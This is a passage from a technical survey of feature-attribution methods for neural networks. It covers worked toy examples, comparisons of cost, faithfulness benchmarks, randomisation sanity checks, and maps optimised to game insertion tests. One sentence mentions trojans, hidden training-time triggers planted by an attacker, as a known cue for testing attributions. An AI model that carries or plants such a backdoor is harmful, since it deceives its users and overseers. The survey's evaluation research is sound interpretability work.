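$$y = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$$

at the input (1, 1). *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* uses it to illustrate saturation. The output is 0 when both inputs are 0, and 1 when either or both are 1, so the inputs are redundant in the same way as features A and B in the four-feature case.

At (1, 1), the ReLU receives $1 - 1 - 1 = -1$ and outputs 0. The ReLU is flat there, so the gradient and gradient times input are both (0, 0). Occlusion also gives (0, 0), because setting either input to 0 raises the ReLU's input only to 0, so it still outputs 0 and $y$ stays at 1.

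Freezing the ReLU means replacing it with the recorded ratio of its output to its input, which is $0/(-1) = 0$. The network becomes $y = 1 - 0 \times (1 - x_1 - x_2)$, so the method attributes the whole output to the constant 1. The inputs affect the output here by switching the ReLU off. Its recorded activation is then zero, so no rule for dividing that activation could give the inputs any credit.

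Integrated gradients, with a baseline of (0, 0), moves along the points $(\alpha, \alpha)$. The ReLU receives $1 - 2\alpha$, so the slope of $y$ in each input is 1 until $\alpha = \tfrac12$ and 0 after that:

$$\phi_1 = \phi_2 = (1 - 0)\left(\int_0^{1/2} 1\, d\alpha + \int_{1/2}^{1} 0\, d\alpha\right) = 0.5.$$

An input's Shapley value is its average contribution over the two orders in which $x_1$ and $x_2$ can be added. Whichever input comes first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other then adds nothing, so each gets 0.5.

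DeepLIFT compares the run with a baseline run on (0, 0). From the baseline to the actual run, the ReLU's input falls from 1 to −1 and its output falls from 1 to 0, so the multiplier is $(-1)/(-2) = 0.5$. Each input lowers the ReLU's input by 1, which lowers its output by 0.5 and raises $y$ by 0.5, so the scores are again (0.5, 0.5).

A frozen division can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function. For nonnegative inputs, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ has the same output as the first network. At (1, 1), its two units have activations of 2 and 1. If the method also shares constants among the inputs, as DecompX does, each input contributes 1 to the first unit and $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$ to the second, so the scores are (0.5, 0.5). In the first network, this rule has no basis for sharing constants, because neither input contributes anything after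 the ReLU.

### A gate and its content

The second network is $y = g v$, evaluated at $g = 1$ and $v = 3$. It represents one step of attention, in which the value $v$ is the content and the weight $g$ sets how much of it reaches the output.

The derivative of $y$ is $v = 3$ with respect to $g$ and $g = 1$ with respect to $v$, so the gradient is (3, 1). Multiplying the gradient by the inputs gives $(1 \times 3, 3 \times 1) = (3, 3)$. Occlusion gives the same scores, because setting either factor to 0 lowers the output from 3 to 0. With both methods, the two scores add up to 6, twice the output. Freezing $g$ at 1 leaves $y = 1 \times v$, a linear function of $v$ alone, so the scores are (0, 3).

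On the path from (0, 0), integrated gradients passes through the points $(\alpha, 3\alpha)$:

$$\phi_g = 1 \times \int_0^1 3\alpha\, d\alpha = 1.5, \qquad \phi_v = 3 \times \int_0^1 \alpha\, d\alpha = 1.5.$$

Shapley values also give each factor 1.5, because whichever factor is added second adds the whole 3, and each factor comes second in one of the two possible orders. The equal-split rule in AttnLRP gives each factor 1.5 by definition.

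Achtibat and colleagues prove that this rule matches Shapley values with a zero baseline for a product of any number of factors. The product stays at zero until the last factor is changed from zero to its actual value, and each of $N$ factors is last in $1/N$ of the orders. They also derive the rule from a linear approximation. At (1, 3), the approximation is $3g + v - 3$. Its first two terms both equal 3, which matches gradient times input, and adding half of the constant −3 to each gives (1.5, 1.5). But the match with Shapley values holds only for a single product operation. For $2 \times 3 \times 4$, Shapley values give each factor 8, while splitting one multiplication at a time gives 12 to the factor multiplied last and 6 to each of the others.

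| Method | First network, scores for $x_1$ and $x_2$ | Sum (output 1) | Second network, scores for $g$ and $v$ | Sum (output 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (0, 0) | – | (3, 1) | – |
| Gradient times input | (0, 0) | 0 | (3, 3) | 6 |
| Occlusion | (0, 0) | 0 | (3, 3) | 6 |
| Recorded ReLU or gate frozen | (0, 0), constant 1 | 1 | (0, 3) | 3 |
| AttnLRP | (0, 0), constant 1 | 1 | (1.5, 1.5) | 3 |
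| Integrated gradients | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | (1.5, 1.5) | 3 |
| Shapley values | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | (1.5, 1.5) | 3 |
| DeepLIFT | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | no rule | – |

DeepLIFT's original rules cover linear layers and functions of a single input, so a product needs an extra rule. DeltaTrace's rule for products gives (1.5, 1.5).

### Which question each answer fits

Suppose the first network approves a loan if the applicant has either a sufficient salary or a guarantor, and this applicant has both. Losing only the salary wouldn't change the decision, and occlusion's score of zero correctly reflects that. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* treats the zero as a failure, which is fair only if the score is read as a share of the credit. On that reading, (0.5, 0.5) is better, because the approval depends on the applicant having at least one of the two. Reading (0, 0)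 as showing that neither matters would be a serious mistake, because losing both would reverse the decision.

For the gate, (3, 3) correctly shows that the output needs both factors, but the scores add up to 6, so they can't be shares of 3. The frozen answer, (0, 3), shows where the content came from, given that the head attended there. Freezing $v$ instead of $g$ would give (3, 0), and choosing between them requires knowing what attention does, because the arithmetic alone doesn't identify $g$ as the gate. The scores (1.5, 1.5) credit both factors but don't distinguish their roles.

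The plain gradient measures only how fast the output changes with each input, and it depends on the inputs' units. Recording $v$ as 30 instead of 3 and dividing it by ten inside the network changes the gradient from (3, 1) to (3, 0.1) but leaves all the other scores unchanged.

### Where the disagreement comes from

The numerical error in some of these methods doesn't explain the results in the table. If integrated gradients uses $n$ equally spaced points ending at the input, each score for the first network is 0.4 with 10 points, 0.49 with 100 and 0.497 with 300. The scores approach 0.5 as $n$ grows, while the zeros from occlusion and the gradient are already exact. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) notes that researchers studying networks' internal mechanisms rediscovered the one-point version, gradient times input, and named it attribution patching.

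The gap between occlusion and Shapley values has an exact formula. For two inputs and a zero baseline, define the interaction as

$$I = y(x_1, x_2) - y(x_1, 0) - y(0, x_2) + y(0, 0).$$

An input's Shapley value is the average of its effect when added first and its effect when added second. Occlusion measures only the second of these, and subtracting gives

$$\text{occlusion score} = \text{Shapley value} + \tfrac12 I.$$

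In the first network, $I = 1 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -1$, so occlusion gives $0.5 - 0.5 = 0$. In the second, $I = 3$, so occlusion gives $1.5 + 1.5 = 3$. If a network only adds up separate effects of its inputs, $I$ is zero and the two methods give the same result.

Sarpong and Commey conclude that when methods make different choices, their disagreement reflects those choices and not the model. They are right about the cause, but the conclusion is slightly too strong, because the size of the gap between two scores can still be informative. Here a negative gap shows that the inputs are substitutes, and a positive gap shows that they are complements.

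The baseline accounts for the frozen answer to the second network. A weight of zero is an odd reference for attention, since a head's weights must sum to one. If the reference weight is $g'$ and the reference content is still 0, both integrated gradients and Shapley values give

$$\phi_g = 1.5\,(1 - g'), \qquad \phi_v = 1.5\,(1 + g').$$

If the comparison run spreads attention evenly over four tokens, $g' = 0.25$ and the scores are (1.125, 1.875). If the gate is already open in that run, $g' = 1$ and the scores are (0, 3), so in this network the comparison is equivalent to freezing $g$.

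The methods show similar disagreements on trained networks built from products. You and colleagues trained small attention networks with no softmax or ReLU on handwritten digits. In these networks, the effects of removing single pixels had a correlation of −0.37 with integrated gradients and 0.07 or −0.07 with AttnLRP, depending on the order of multiplication. The negative signs are hard to interpret, because You and colleagues divide each map by its sum, which reverses any map whose scores add up to a negative number. But the methods clearly agree little, and neither softmax nor ReLU can be the cause.

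### Access and computation

Perturbation methods need the least access to the model. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) notes that occlusion works even on a third party's image-recognition service. Occlusion also works on models without useful derivatives, such as decision trees. Exact Shapley values are practical to compute for trees because the TreeSHAP algorithm uses their structure. According to Sarpong and Commey, its running time grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the depth, instead of doubling with each added feature.

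Gradient methods need derivatives, which standard software provides for any differentiable network. Methods that divide up recorded activations usually also need code for each type of layer. DeepLIFT needs this code too. Captum's version supports only the Rescale rule and a small set of nonlinear functions, and its developers have to add other functions separately.

The next table gives the number of passes for the 14-token sentence about John and Mary and for a 1,000-token prompt. The counts for occlusion and sampled Shapley values exclude the clean run.

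| Method | What it needs from the network | Baseline | 14 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | Attention weights | None | 1 forward | 1 forward |
| DePass | Weights and activations | None | 1 forward, up to 14 vectors per position | 1 forward, up to 1,000 vectors per position |
| Gradient times input | Derivatives | Zero, implicitly | 1 forward, 1 backward | 1 forward, 1 backward |
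| AttnLRP | Weights, activations, a rule for each layer type | None to choose | 1 forward, 1 backward | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| DeepLIFT | Weights, activations, a rule for each layer type | Yes | 2 forward, 1 backward | 2 forward, 1 backward |
| Integrated gradients, 50 points | Derivatives | Yes | 50 forward, 50 backward | 50 forward, 50 backward |
| Occlusion | Output only | Yes | 14 forward | 1,000 forward |
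| Shapley values, 100 sampled orders | Output only | Yes | 1,400 forward | 100,000 forward |
| Exact Shapley values | Output only | Yes | 16,384 forward | about $10^{301}$ forward |

The last row assumes that the software runs each subset once. Captum lists many more passes for its own exact version, which goes through every order of the features. For 14 tokens, that would take about 1.2 trillion passes.

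Computing time isn't proportional to the number of passes through the network. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) measured 0.046 seconds per short text for DeepLIFT and 0.454 seconds for integrated gradients with 300 points. Integrated gradients took only about ten times as long, presumably because the hardware processed many points at once. Sequential integrated gradients, which follows a separate path for each word, took 4.66 seconds. Relevance propagation needs relatively little computation, about three times that of a single forward pass according to *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) more cautiously puts it at up to ten times the original computation, depending on the implementation.

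Zhang and McMillan timed three perturbation methods for images, using VGG16 on a single RTX 3090 graphics card. RISE took 6.34 seconds per map. Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the mask of a given size with the greatest effect on the class score, took 33.50 seconds. Their own method also optimises masks, with 100 steps at each of five sizes, but took 1.58 seconds. These are averages over 100 images, using the largest batches that each method and the card's memory allowed, so a single map may take longer.

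For text, *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (2024) found that the running time of LIME and SHAP depends mostly on the number of forward passes, and that longer texts need more passes for the same accuracy. The length of the text in each pass also matters. The paper's own method, SLALOM, fits its simple model to much shorter texts and was about twice as fast as LIME and almost five times as fast as SHAP. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) avoids reruns by computing Shapley values from attention weights and their gradients, which takes one forward and one backward pass. It can do this because it divides up a quantity based on attention instead of the network's output on altered inputs, so its scores measure something different from ordinary Shapley values.

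Perturbation methods often use less memory than gradient methods. *AtMan* (2023), which introduces a perturbation method that suppresses tokens inside the attention layers, attributes the high memory use of gradient methods to the backward pass. That pass needs activations from every layer, whereas a forward run can discard each layer's activations once later layers no longer need them. Checkpointing reduces the difference by storing only some layers' activations and recomputing the rest. Achtibat and colleagues report that, with checkpointing, AttnLRP needs two forward passes and one backward pass, and its memory use grows with the square root of the number of layers. An 80-layer model would then store roughly 9 layers' activations instead of 80.

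Perturbation methods can use spare memory to run many altered inputs in parallel, but the total computation stays the same. Achtibat and colleagues ran KernelSHAP on a vision transformer but left it out of their tests on large language models because it would have required too much computation.

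## Which methods do best when their faithfulness is measured?

Insertion and deletion, two standard tests, can rank the same methods in nearly opposite orders. Zhang and McMillan ran both on 3,000 ImageNet photographs, filling missing pixels with a constant colour. On insertion with VGG16, where higher is better, Grad-CAM scored 0.453 and integrated gradients 0.098. On deletion, where lower is better, Grad-CAM scored 0.102 and integrated gradients 0.039.

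| Method | VGG16, insertion | VGG16, deletion | ResNet50, insertion | ResNet50, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.098 | 0.039 | 0.154 | 0.065 |
| Plain gradient | 0.210 | 0.076 | 0.257 | 0.125 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.339 | 0.075 | 0.395 | 0.117 |
| RISE | 0.431 | 0.103 | 0.480 | 0.125 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.453 | 0.102 | 0.563 | 0.139 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.477 | 0.119 | 0.553 | 0.142 |
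| LIFT-CAM | 0.483 | 0.097 | 0.554 | 0.141 |
| Score-CAM | 0.486 | 0.101 | 0.554 | 0.145 |

The methods at the top of the table give high scores to scattered single pixels, while those at the bottom highlight solid patches. That difference alone could produce much of the pattern in the table.

### Scattered pixels and solid patches

The first layer of VGG16 applies filters to windows of 3 by 3 pixels. If a test removes 20% of the pixels in a 224 by 224 image as one square block, about 79% of the windows stay intact. If the removed pixels are scattered at random, a window stays intact only if all nine of its pixels remain, which happens with probability $0.8^9$, or about 13%. Scattered deletion therefore damages nearly every edge and texture in the image, whichever pixels it removes.

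Insertion has the opposite bias. Restoring 20% of the pixels as a block completes about 19% of the windows. Restoring them at random completes a given window with probability $0.2^9$, so the image would usually contain no complete window. A network that can recognise a dog from its face on a blank canvas would probably not recognise it from a random 20% of the pixels.

Zhang and McMillan's measurements fit this explanation. They compared the activations in VGG16's last feature block during insertion with those for the original image. The mean squared difference was 1.17 for integrated gradients and between 0.57 and 0.73 for Grad-CAM++, LIFT-CAM, RISE and Extremal Perturbation. So the low insertion score of integrated gradients comes largely from images unlike any photograph, and is weak evidence that its top pixels were unimportant. Its excellent deletion score is hard to interpret for the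 same reason. The benchmark doesn't include a random order of pixels, which would show how much scattering alone affects the scores.

Differences among the class activation methods are much smaller, and their order changes with the network and dataset. Grad-CAM has the lowest insertion score of the four on VGG16 and the highest on ResNet50, but on a dataset of bird photographs it ranks first with VGG16 as well. RISE beat existing methods in its own paper's tests, but here all four class activation methods beat it on insertion. Zhang and McMillan recomputed every score under one protocol because the images, target class, replacement value and number of steps all affect the result. Scores from different papers are therefore not comparable, even when the test has the same name.

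### Deleting words or replacing them

Text has no direct equivalent of a blurred canvas, but one can replace words instead of deleting them. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, compared the two. They kept the 20% of tokens that a method scored highest and either deleted the rest or replaced them with stretches of other texts from the same dataset, after filtering out words that would give away the label. They then measured how much of the prediction remained:

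$$\text{retention} = \frac{s(r) - s(\emptyset)}{s(x) - s(\emptyset)},$$

where $s(x)$ is the prediction score for the full text, $s(r)$ the score with only the selected tokens kept, and $s(\emptyset)$ the score for an empty input. If a review scores 0.78, its top words 0.72 and an empty input 0.50, the top words retain 79% of the prediction.

That number means little without a comparison to randomly chosen words. Basu and Chakraborty repeated the measurement with 50 random word sets of the same size and reported the win rate, which is the share of those sets that the method's words beat. A method no better than chance has a win rate of about 50%.

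The study tested gradients and attention weights, averaged over all layers and heads, in seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The four English tasks were classifying sentiment in single sentences (SST-2) and in whole film reviews (IMDB), judging whether one sentence follows from another (e-SNLI), and classifying news by topic. The study also included sentiment classification in six other languages.

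The deletion and replacement results differed most for the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI. Gradients had a win rate between 83 and 84% with both. Attention's win rate was slightly higher with deletion, at 86.4%, but only 42.6% with replacement, about 40 points below that of gradients.

*ICE* summarises the gaps between the two ways of removing words as 8 to 44 percentage points, which makes gaps that large sound more typical than they are. For attention on the three tasks with short texts, only six of the 21 gaps reach 8 points, and the median is 1.7. The choice of removal method usually matters little on those tasks, but occasionally it reverses the conclusion. On whole reviews, replacement gave the higher win rate for four of the seven models, including both Llama models, by more than 20 points each. Basu and Chakraborty think this is probably because deleting most of a long review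 badly degrades the input.

Comparison with random sets also reveals failures that an ordinary deletion score would hide. In 18 of the 56 English combinations of model, task and method, the win rate under deletion was below 50%. Fourteen of these used gradients, so gradients did worse than random words in half of their combinations. Some of these cases were effectively ties, such as one at 49.6%, but others weren't. For a review that called a film "gorgeous, witty, seductive", the gradient method picked out the word "a".

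Still, this doesn't establish that attention is better. It beat gradients on SST-2 in all seven models under deletion, but the highest win rate in the English tests, 97.2%, came from gradients in Llama 3.1 on e-SNLI. Win rates also varied with the wording of the prompt. Across three prompts for GPT-2 on e-SNLI, the gradient's win rate was 14.7, 24.0 and 68.6%, and attention's was 63.7, 95.5 and 65.9%. However, GPT-2 answered only about a third of these questions correctly, the same as guessing among three answers, so those results come from a model that couldn't do the task.

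Agreement with human annotations doesn't help to choose a method either. Basu and Chakraborty found almost no correlation (below 0.04 in all three models they checked) between a method's win rate and its overlap with the words people marked as important.

### Tests that reward keeping more words

Some researchers remove words at random, with probabilities that depend on the words' scores, instead of using a fixed rank as the cutoff. In the soft sufficiency test, a token's embedding is kept with probability equal to its score and otherwise set to zero. The test then measures how close the model's output stays to the original, relative to the output when every embedding is zero, and higher values are better.

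Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, noticed that the expected number of surviving words is simply the sum of the scores. A method that gives every word a high score keeps most of the text, so it does well whatever its ranking. Their correction raises all the scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average probability of keeping a word equals a target $\pi$:

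$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi,$$

where $m$ is the number of tokens. For example, three words with scores of 0.81, 0.25 and 0.04 keep 1.1 words on average. With $\alpha = \tfrac12$, the scores become 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, which keep 1.6 words, and the order stays the same. Huang and Chan repeat this for targets from 5 to 95% and report the area under the resulting curve.

The next table shows the effect for film reviews with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. Grad-ELLM is Huang and Chan's own method, which combines gradients with attention. The two score columns use different scales, so only the order within each column matters.

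| Method | Words kept without the correction | Uncorrected score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 | 0.551 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.590 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 | 0.574 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.585 |
| Attention in the last layer | 17 | 0.052 | 0.603 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.592 |

The correction moves random scores from second place to last, and Value Zeroing from last to second. It is therefore necessary, and uncorrected soft scores from earlier papers are unreliable unless the methods happened to keep similar amounts of text.

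The companion test, soft comprehensiveness, removes each word with probability equal to its attribution score and gives a higher result for a larger change in output. It remains a poor measure of faithfulness after the correction. Averaged over five datasets with Llama, random scores got 0.779, slightly more than attention at 0.768 and Value Zeroing at 0.766. Grad-ELLM came first with 0.919, but mostly because of BoolQ, a dataset in which the model answers yes-or-no questions about a passage. Results on BoolQ ranged from 1.56 to 2.40, while all the others were below 1. Without BoolQ, the averages are 0.57 for Value Zeroing and attention and 0.55 for Grad-ELLM.

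In the same paper, Huang and Chan also ran an older kind of test, which gave more consistent results. They removed and restored words in order of score and recorded how often the model's answer changed. Attention and Value Zeroing beat all four standard gradient methods on both sentiment datasets but lost to all four on BoolQ. This held for both removal and restoration, and in both Llama and Mistral, so the task seems to matter more than the model here. One possible reason is that a word such as "dreadful" almost determines a review's sentiment by itself, while a question requires the model to combine information from several places, which makes a position's attention weight less informative about the original word there.

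### Networks in which part of the input cannot matter

All of these tests alter the input, so it is hard to tell whether a poor result comes from a bad attribution or from the network behaving unusually on an unusual input. In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) instead changed how the network connects to the image, so that part of the right answer is known in advance.

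The starting point was an existing test that arranges four images of different classes in a 2-by-2 grid and measures what share of a class's positive attribution falls on its own image. A uniform map would score 25%. The test's weakness is that the network sees the whole grid. If two of the images show dogs of different breeds, fur in one may raise the network's score for the other breed, and the test would penalize a method for correctly marking that fur.

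In their version, called DiFull, each image passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own classifier at the end, so the other three images have no connection to the output being explained. Rao and colleagues also put images of the same class in two opposite corners to detect methods that highlight everything resembling the class, whether or not the network used it.

Grad-CAM failed in this way and marked both corners, because it applies a single weight to all positions in a channel. The masked VGG16 exposed the same error. Layer-CAM avoided it by weighting each position separately. Gradient methods were almost perfect, because the derivative of an output with respect to a disconnected pixel is exactly zero. Occlusion also did well, since covering a disconnected image doesn't change the output.

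RISE did poorly, although it is also a perturbation method. Rao and colleagues attribute this to its random masks, which give a disconnected pixel credit whenever it happens to be visible along with the relevant image. The test's scoring probably makes RISE look worse, because RISE would give irrelevant pixels positive scores even with unlimited masks.

A good result on DiFull shows only that a method assigns importance to the part of the input that can affect the output. The plain gradient passes no matter how noisy it is inside the correct image, and Rao and colleagues call the test a necessary but not sufficient condition. Failing it is more informative, because a pixel with no connection to the output should not get a positive score under any definition of importance.

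### Planted cues and known programs

Another way to know which part of an image a network uses is to design its training task. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) drew shapes next to handwritten digits and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Both reached 99% accuracy, which they could only do by using the right object. In a harder version, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. The plain gradient highlighted the deciding object in both versions, as did guided backpropagation, a variant that sets negative values to zero as it passes gradients back through each ReLU. Yona and Greenfeld show example maps but don't score them.

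Planted shortcuts work the same way, and both Grad-CAM and the plain gradient nearly always found the corner marker in the textbook exercise. Testers can also use a trojan, a hidden trigger that an attacker plants during training to force a chosen answer, as a known cue. But these are easy cases for attribution, because one small feature decides the output almost alone. Methods' results differ most when features are redundant or depend on one another, which is usually not the case with a planted cue.

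A tester who compiles a transformer's weights from a known program also knows every intermediate step, and can catch a method that credits tokens the program never reads. But the program doesn't determine a single correct score for each token it does read. The gate network $y = gv$ is in effect a one-line program, and $(3, 3)$, $(0, 3)$ and $(1.5, 1.5)$ were all reasonable answers to different questions about it. Testers therefore have to state whether a score should measure the effect of removing a token, its share of the output or its role in the program before they can say which method is best.

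### Comparing methods at the same layer

People usually compute Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer and integrated gradients at the input pixels, so Grad-CAM explains only the short final part of the network, while integrated gradients explains all of it. Rao and colleagues removed this difference by applying each method at the input, a middle layer and the final convolutional layer.

On the ordinary grid, where every image can affect the output, integrated gradients and gradient times input located the right image little better than chance when applied at the input, but about as well as Grad-CAM when applied at the final layer. Grad-CAM did badly at earlier layers. The same trends appeared in all seven networks tested. Much of Grad-CAM's apparent advantage over gradients therefore comes from the layer rather than the method. On DiFull, which tests whether a method gives credit to images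 that cannot affect the output, gradient methods did better than Grad-CAM even at the final layer.

Blurring an attribution map also has a surprisingly large effect. Rao and colleagues computed integrated gradients at the input pixels of VGG19, then smoothed the map with a wide Gaussian filter. The smoothed map located the right image better than Grad-CAM did at the final layer, although the filter contains no information about the network. Averaging over a neighbourhood lets positive and negative scores cancel, leaving the region's net contribution. Comparing coarse and fine methods therefore partly means comparing regional totals with single-pixel scores.

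Smoothing gradient-times-input scores helped in VGG19 but not in ResNets or in a VGG19 with batch normalisation, which recentres the activations between layers. Rao and colleagues suggest that recentring effectively randomises the signs of individual contributions, so summing nearby scores no longer gives a useful result.

LRP did best on the ordinary grid at every layer, but only when it gave enough extra weight $\gamma$ to positive contributions. Values of $\gamma$ up to 0.01 gave poor results at the input, while 0.25 and the positive-only rule gave good ones. Rao and colleagues think the positive-only rule succeeds because it carries the signs of the final layer's attribution back to the pixels. But Sixt and colleagues found that this rule's maps hardly depend on the later layers, so it can score well for finding the right part of the image while leaving out much of the network's computation.

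### Randomising the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced the randomisation test that Sixt and colleagues built on. Adebayo's team randomised the weights of trained networks in stages, from the output layer down, and compared the attribution map at each stage with the original. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels and checked whether the maps differed from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

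The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed because their maps barely changed under randomisation. These maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that involves no training.

For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the signs of the scores became unrelated to the original signs almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. But the absolute values kept much of their order, and the bird in the picture was still visible in the maps, because both methods multiply by the input. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation.

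Later researchers criticised the test without rejecting its basic idea. Yona and Greenfeld argue that the outcome depends on the task. If an image contains only a digit, a map for a random network and a correct map for a trained one may both highlight the digit. In their tasks with several objects, guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks. They conclude that the test gives no reason to prefer the plain gradient over guided backpropagation. That seems too generous to guided backpropagation, since a method that sometimes responds to the weights can still be insensitive to them on ordinary photographs, where people mostly use it.

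Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, have a stronger objection, which concerns how the test measures similarity. Several of them helped to develop LRP, which does badly on the test. A common similarity index contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C},$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two maps in a small patch, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C$ is a constant. If both maps are independent noise, the covariance is zero and the factor is small, which counts as a good result. A method that ignored the network and drew new random numbers each time would get an excellent score. Noisy gradient maps benefit from the same effect, so the amount of change isn't a measure of quality.

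They also show that an accurate map shouldn't change completely when layers are randomised. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of lake or grass, no set of weights above them can make that patch matter, so it should score close to zero both before and after. In a ResNet-34, randomising a single layer left the outputs strongly correlated with the originals, because skip connections carry information around that layer. A faithful map should then stay similar too.

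Binder and colleagues found that guided backpropagation and several LRP variants clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients in an occlusion test. This is nearly the reverse of the randomisation ranking. The test covered 15-pixel-wide patches with a blurred copy of the image, which probably favours smooth maps over scattered ones, so its ranking isn't conclusive either.

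*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) reran the randomisation test on newer networks and again found that some maps kept their structure. In the vision transformer ViT-B/16, an LRP map had a rank correlation of 0.454 with the original after full randomisation, the highest of any method tested. Yet the routes LRP used to pass relevance back through the layers differed from the original routes about as much as those of two random networks differ from each other, so comparing only the final maps can miss a large change inside the network.

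The randomisation test is therefore useful for rejecting a method, or at least for restricting its use. It can't rank the methods that pass.

### Which comparisons hold

AttnLRP did better than other existing methods in two separate deletion tests on vision transformers, in which the most important pixels are removed first. Zhang and McMillan tested five existing methods on DeiT-Small, and AttnLRP had a deletion score of 0.061 (lower is better), against 0.170 to 0.243 for the other four. *Playing the Network Backward* measured how quickly ViT-B/16's score for the predicted class fell as pixels were removed in order of importance. AttnLRP was again the best, ahead of KernelSHAP, SmoothGrad, the plain gradient and the gradient-weighted attention method of Chefer and colleagues. On insertion in DeiT-Small, however, AttnLRP came only third of the five.

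The second benchmark also gives direct evidence that a method can get better at locating the object while getting worse at identifying what the output depends on. Its own method, a variant of LRP, has a setting that concentrates relevance on fewer routes. Choosing this and other settings to match the object's outline raised the share of attribution inside the outline from 0.509 to 0.711, the best of all methods, but worsened the removal score from 6.97 to 7.48 (lower is better). Reporting only one of these scores would give a misleading picture of the method.

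The most dependable finding for convolutional networks is that methods with one weight per channel can highlight regions that have no influence on the output. Coarse maps also do better on insertion, and integrated gradients on deletion, in both networks and both image datasets that Zhang and McMillan used, but these advantages reflect the arrangement of the pixels at least as much as their importance.

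For language models, the evidence doesn't support a general ranking of attention-based and gradient methods, because the order changes with the task, the way words are removed and sometimes the prompt. A random control is the most useful addition to any such comparison, since several well-known methods fail to beat it in some settings. It doesn't remove every bias, though, because maps optimised to score well on insertion would easily beat random pixels whether or not they showed what the network had used.

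## Can an attribution predict the output and still misdescribe the computation?

Zhang and McMillan built a map solely to score well on the insertion test, then examined the network's internals during the test. The network still gave the right answer, but it relied far less on the feature channels that had supported that answer for the original photograph, a change they call pathway rerouting.

The four-feature case shows how an attribution can predict the output and still misdescribe the computation. In the network that uses B only if A is missing, the unit for B is inactive on the full input. But a map that ranks B first can score as well on the insertion test as one that ranks A first, because the test inserts B while A is still missing, so the network uses B.

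### A map optimised for the test

An insertion score depends on the order of the pixels, and a small change to a map usually leaves the order unchanged, so there is no useful gradient to follow. Zhang and McMillan replace the order with soft masks. For each fraction $q$ of the image to be hidden (10, 30, 50, 70 and 90%), every pixel $p$ gets a value $\alpha_q[p]$ between 0 and 1, and the network sees

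$$\tilde x = \alpha_q \odot x + (1-\alpha_q)\odot R,$$

where $R$ is a uniform colour. They adjust the masks in 100 gradient steps per fraction to raise the class's logit, with a penalty that keeps the visible amount close to $1-q$. Each mask includes everything visible in the more restrictive ones, and the final map is the average of the five. The network's weights don't change. They call the procedure ensemble quantile optimisation, or EQO.

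EQO reached an insertion score of 0.729 on VGG16 and 0.849 on ResNet50, while the best of eleven existing methods reached 0.487 and 0.566. Its deletion scores, 0.185 and 0.207, were worse than those of all eleven. Its maps were also badly fragmented, with the largest connected patch holding on average only 2.4% of the top-scoring pixels in 100 images. Scattered pixels normally score badly on insertion, so the optimisation presumably found arrangements of fragments that the network happens to respond to.

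A test with black images supports this explanation. Zhang and McMillan gave EQO a black picture and asked for a map for each ImageNet class except the one the network already predicted. The replacement colour was a uniform grey, so the masks could form patterns of black and grey. The network then predicted the requested class in 92.8% of cases for AlexNet, 94.7% for VGG16, 97.1% for ResNet50 and 100% for ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional network. A black picture contains no evidence for any of these classes, so the evidence must have come from the masks. They ran this check only on EQO and its variants, so it gives no failure rate for methods such as Grad-CAM.

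### Measuring the change inside

The simplest internal measure is the mean squared difference between the activations during the insertion test and those in the clean run. Integrated gradients had the largest difference among the existing methods, but EQO's was about three times as large in VGG16's last feature block, at 3.619. Cosine similarity, which compares only the direction of the activations, was lower for integrated gradients (0.260) than for EQO (0.344). EQO's images therefore probably make the activations much larger than usual, and a change in direction alone doesn't distinguish EQO from the existing methods.

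A large difference also doesn't show that the network stopped using its original evidence. The ratio $\rho$, which Zhang and McMillan added in the 2026 revision of their paper, tests this more directly. On the unaltered photograph, they set channels in the last feature block to zero one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal lowers the class's probability most. They stop when the probability has fallen to half its original value or less. Then they repeat the insertion test with those channels still at zero and calculate

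$$\rho = \frac{\text{insertion score with the supporting channels removed}}{\text{insertion score with all channels}}.$$

In the four-feature case, the original probability is 0.9. Setting the unit that reads A to zero lowers it to 0.3, so this unit is the whole supporting set. Assume the unit for B responds directly to the input and stays off whenever A is present there. The table compares a map that orders the features A, C, D, B with one that orders them B, C, D, A.

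| Features restored | A first, all units | A first, A's unit removed | B first, all units | B first, A's unit removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
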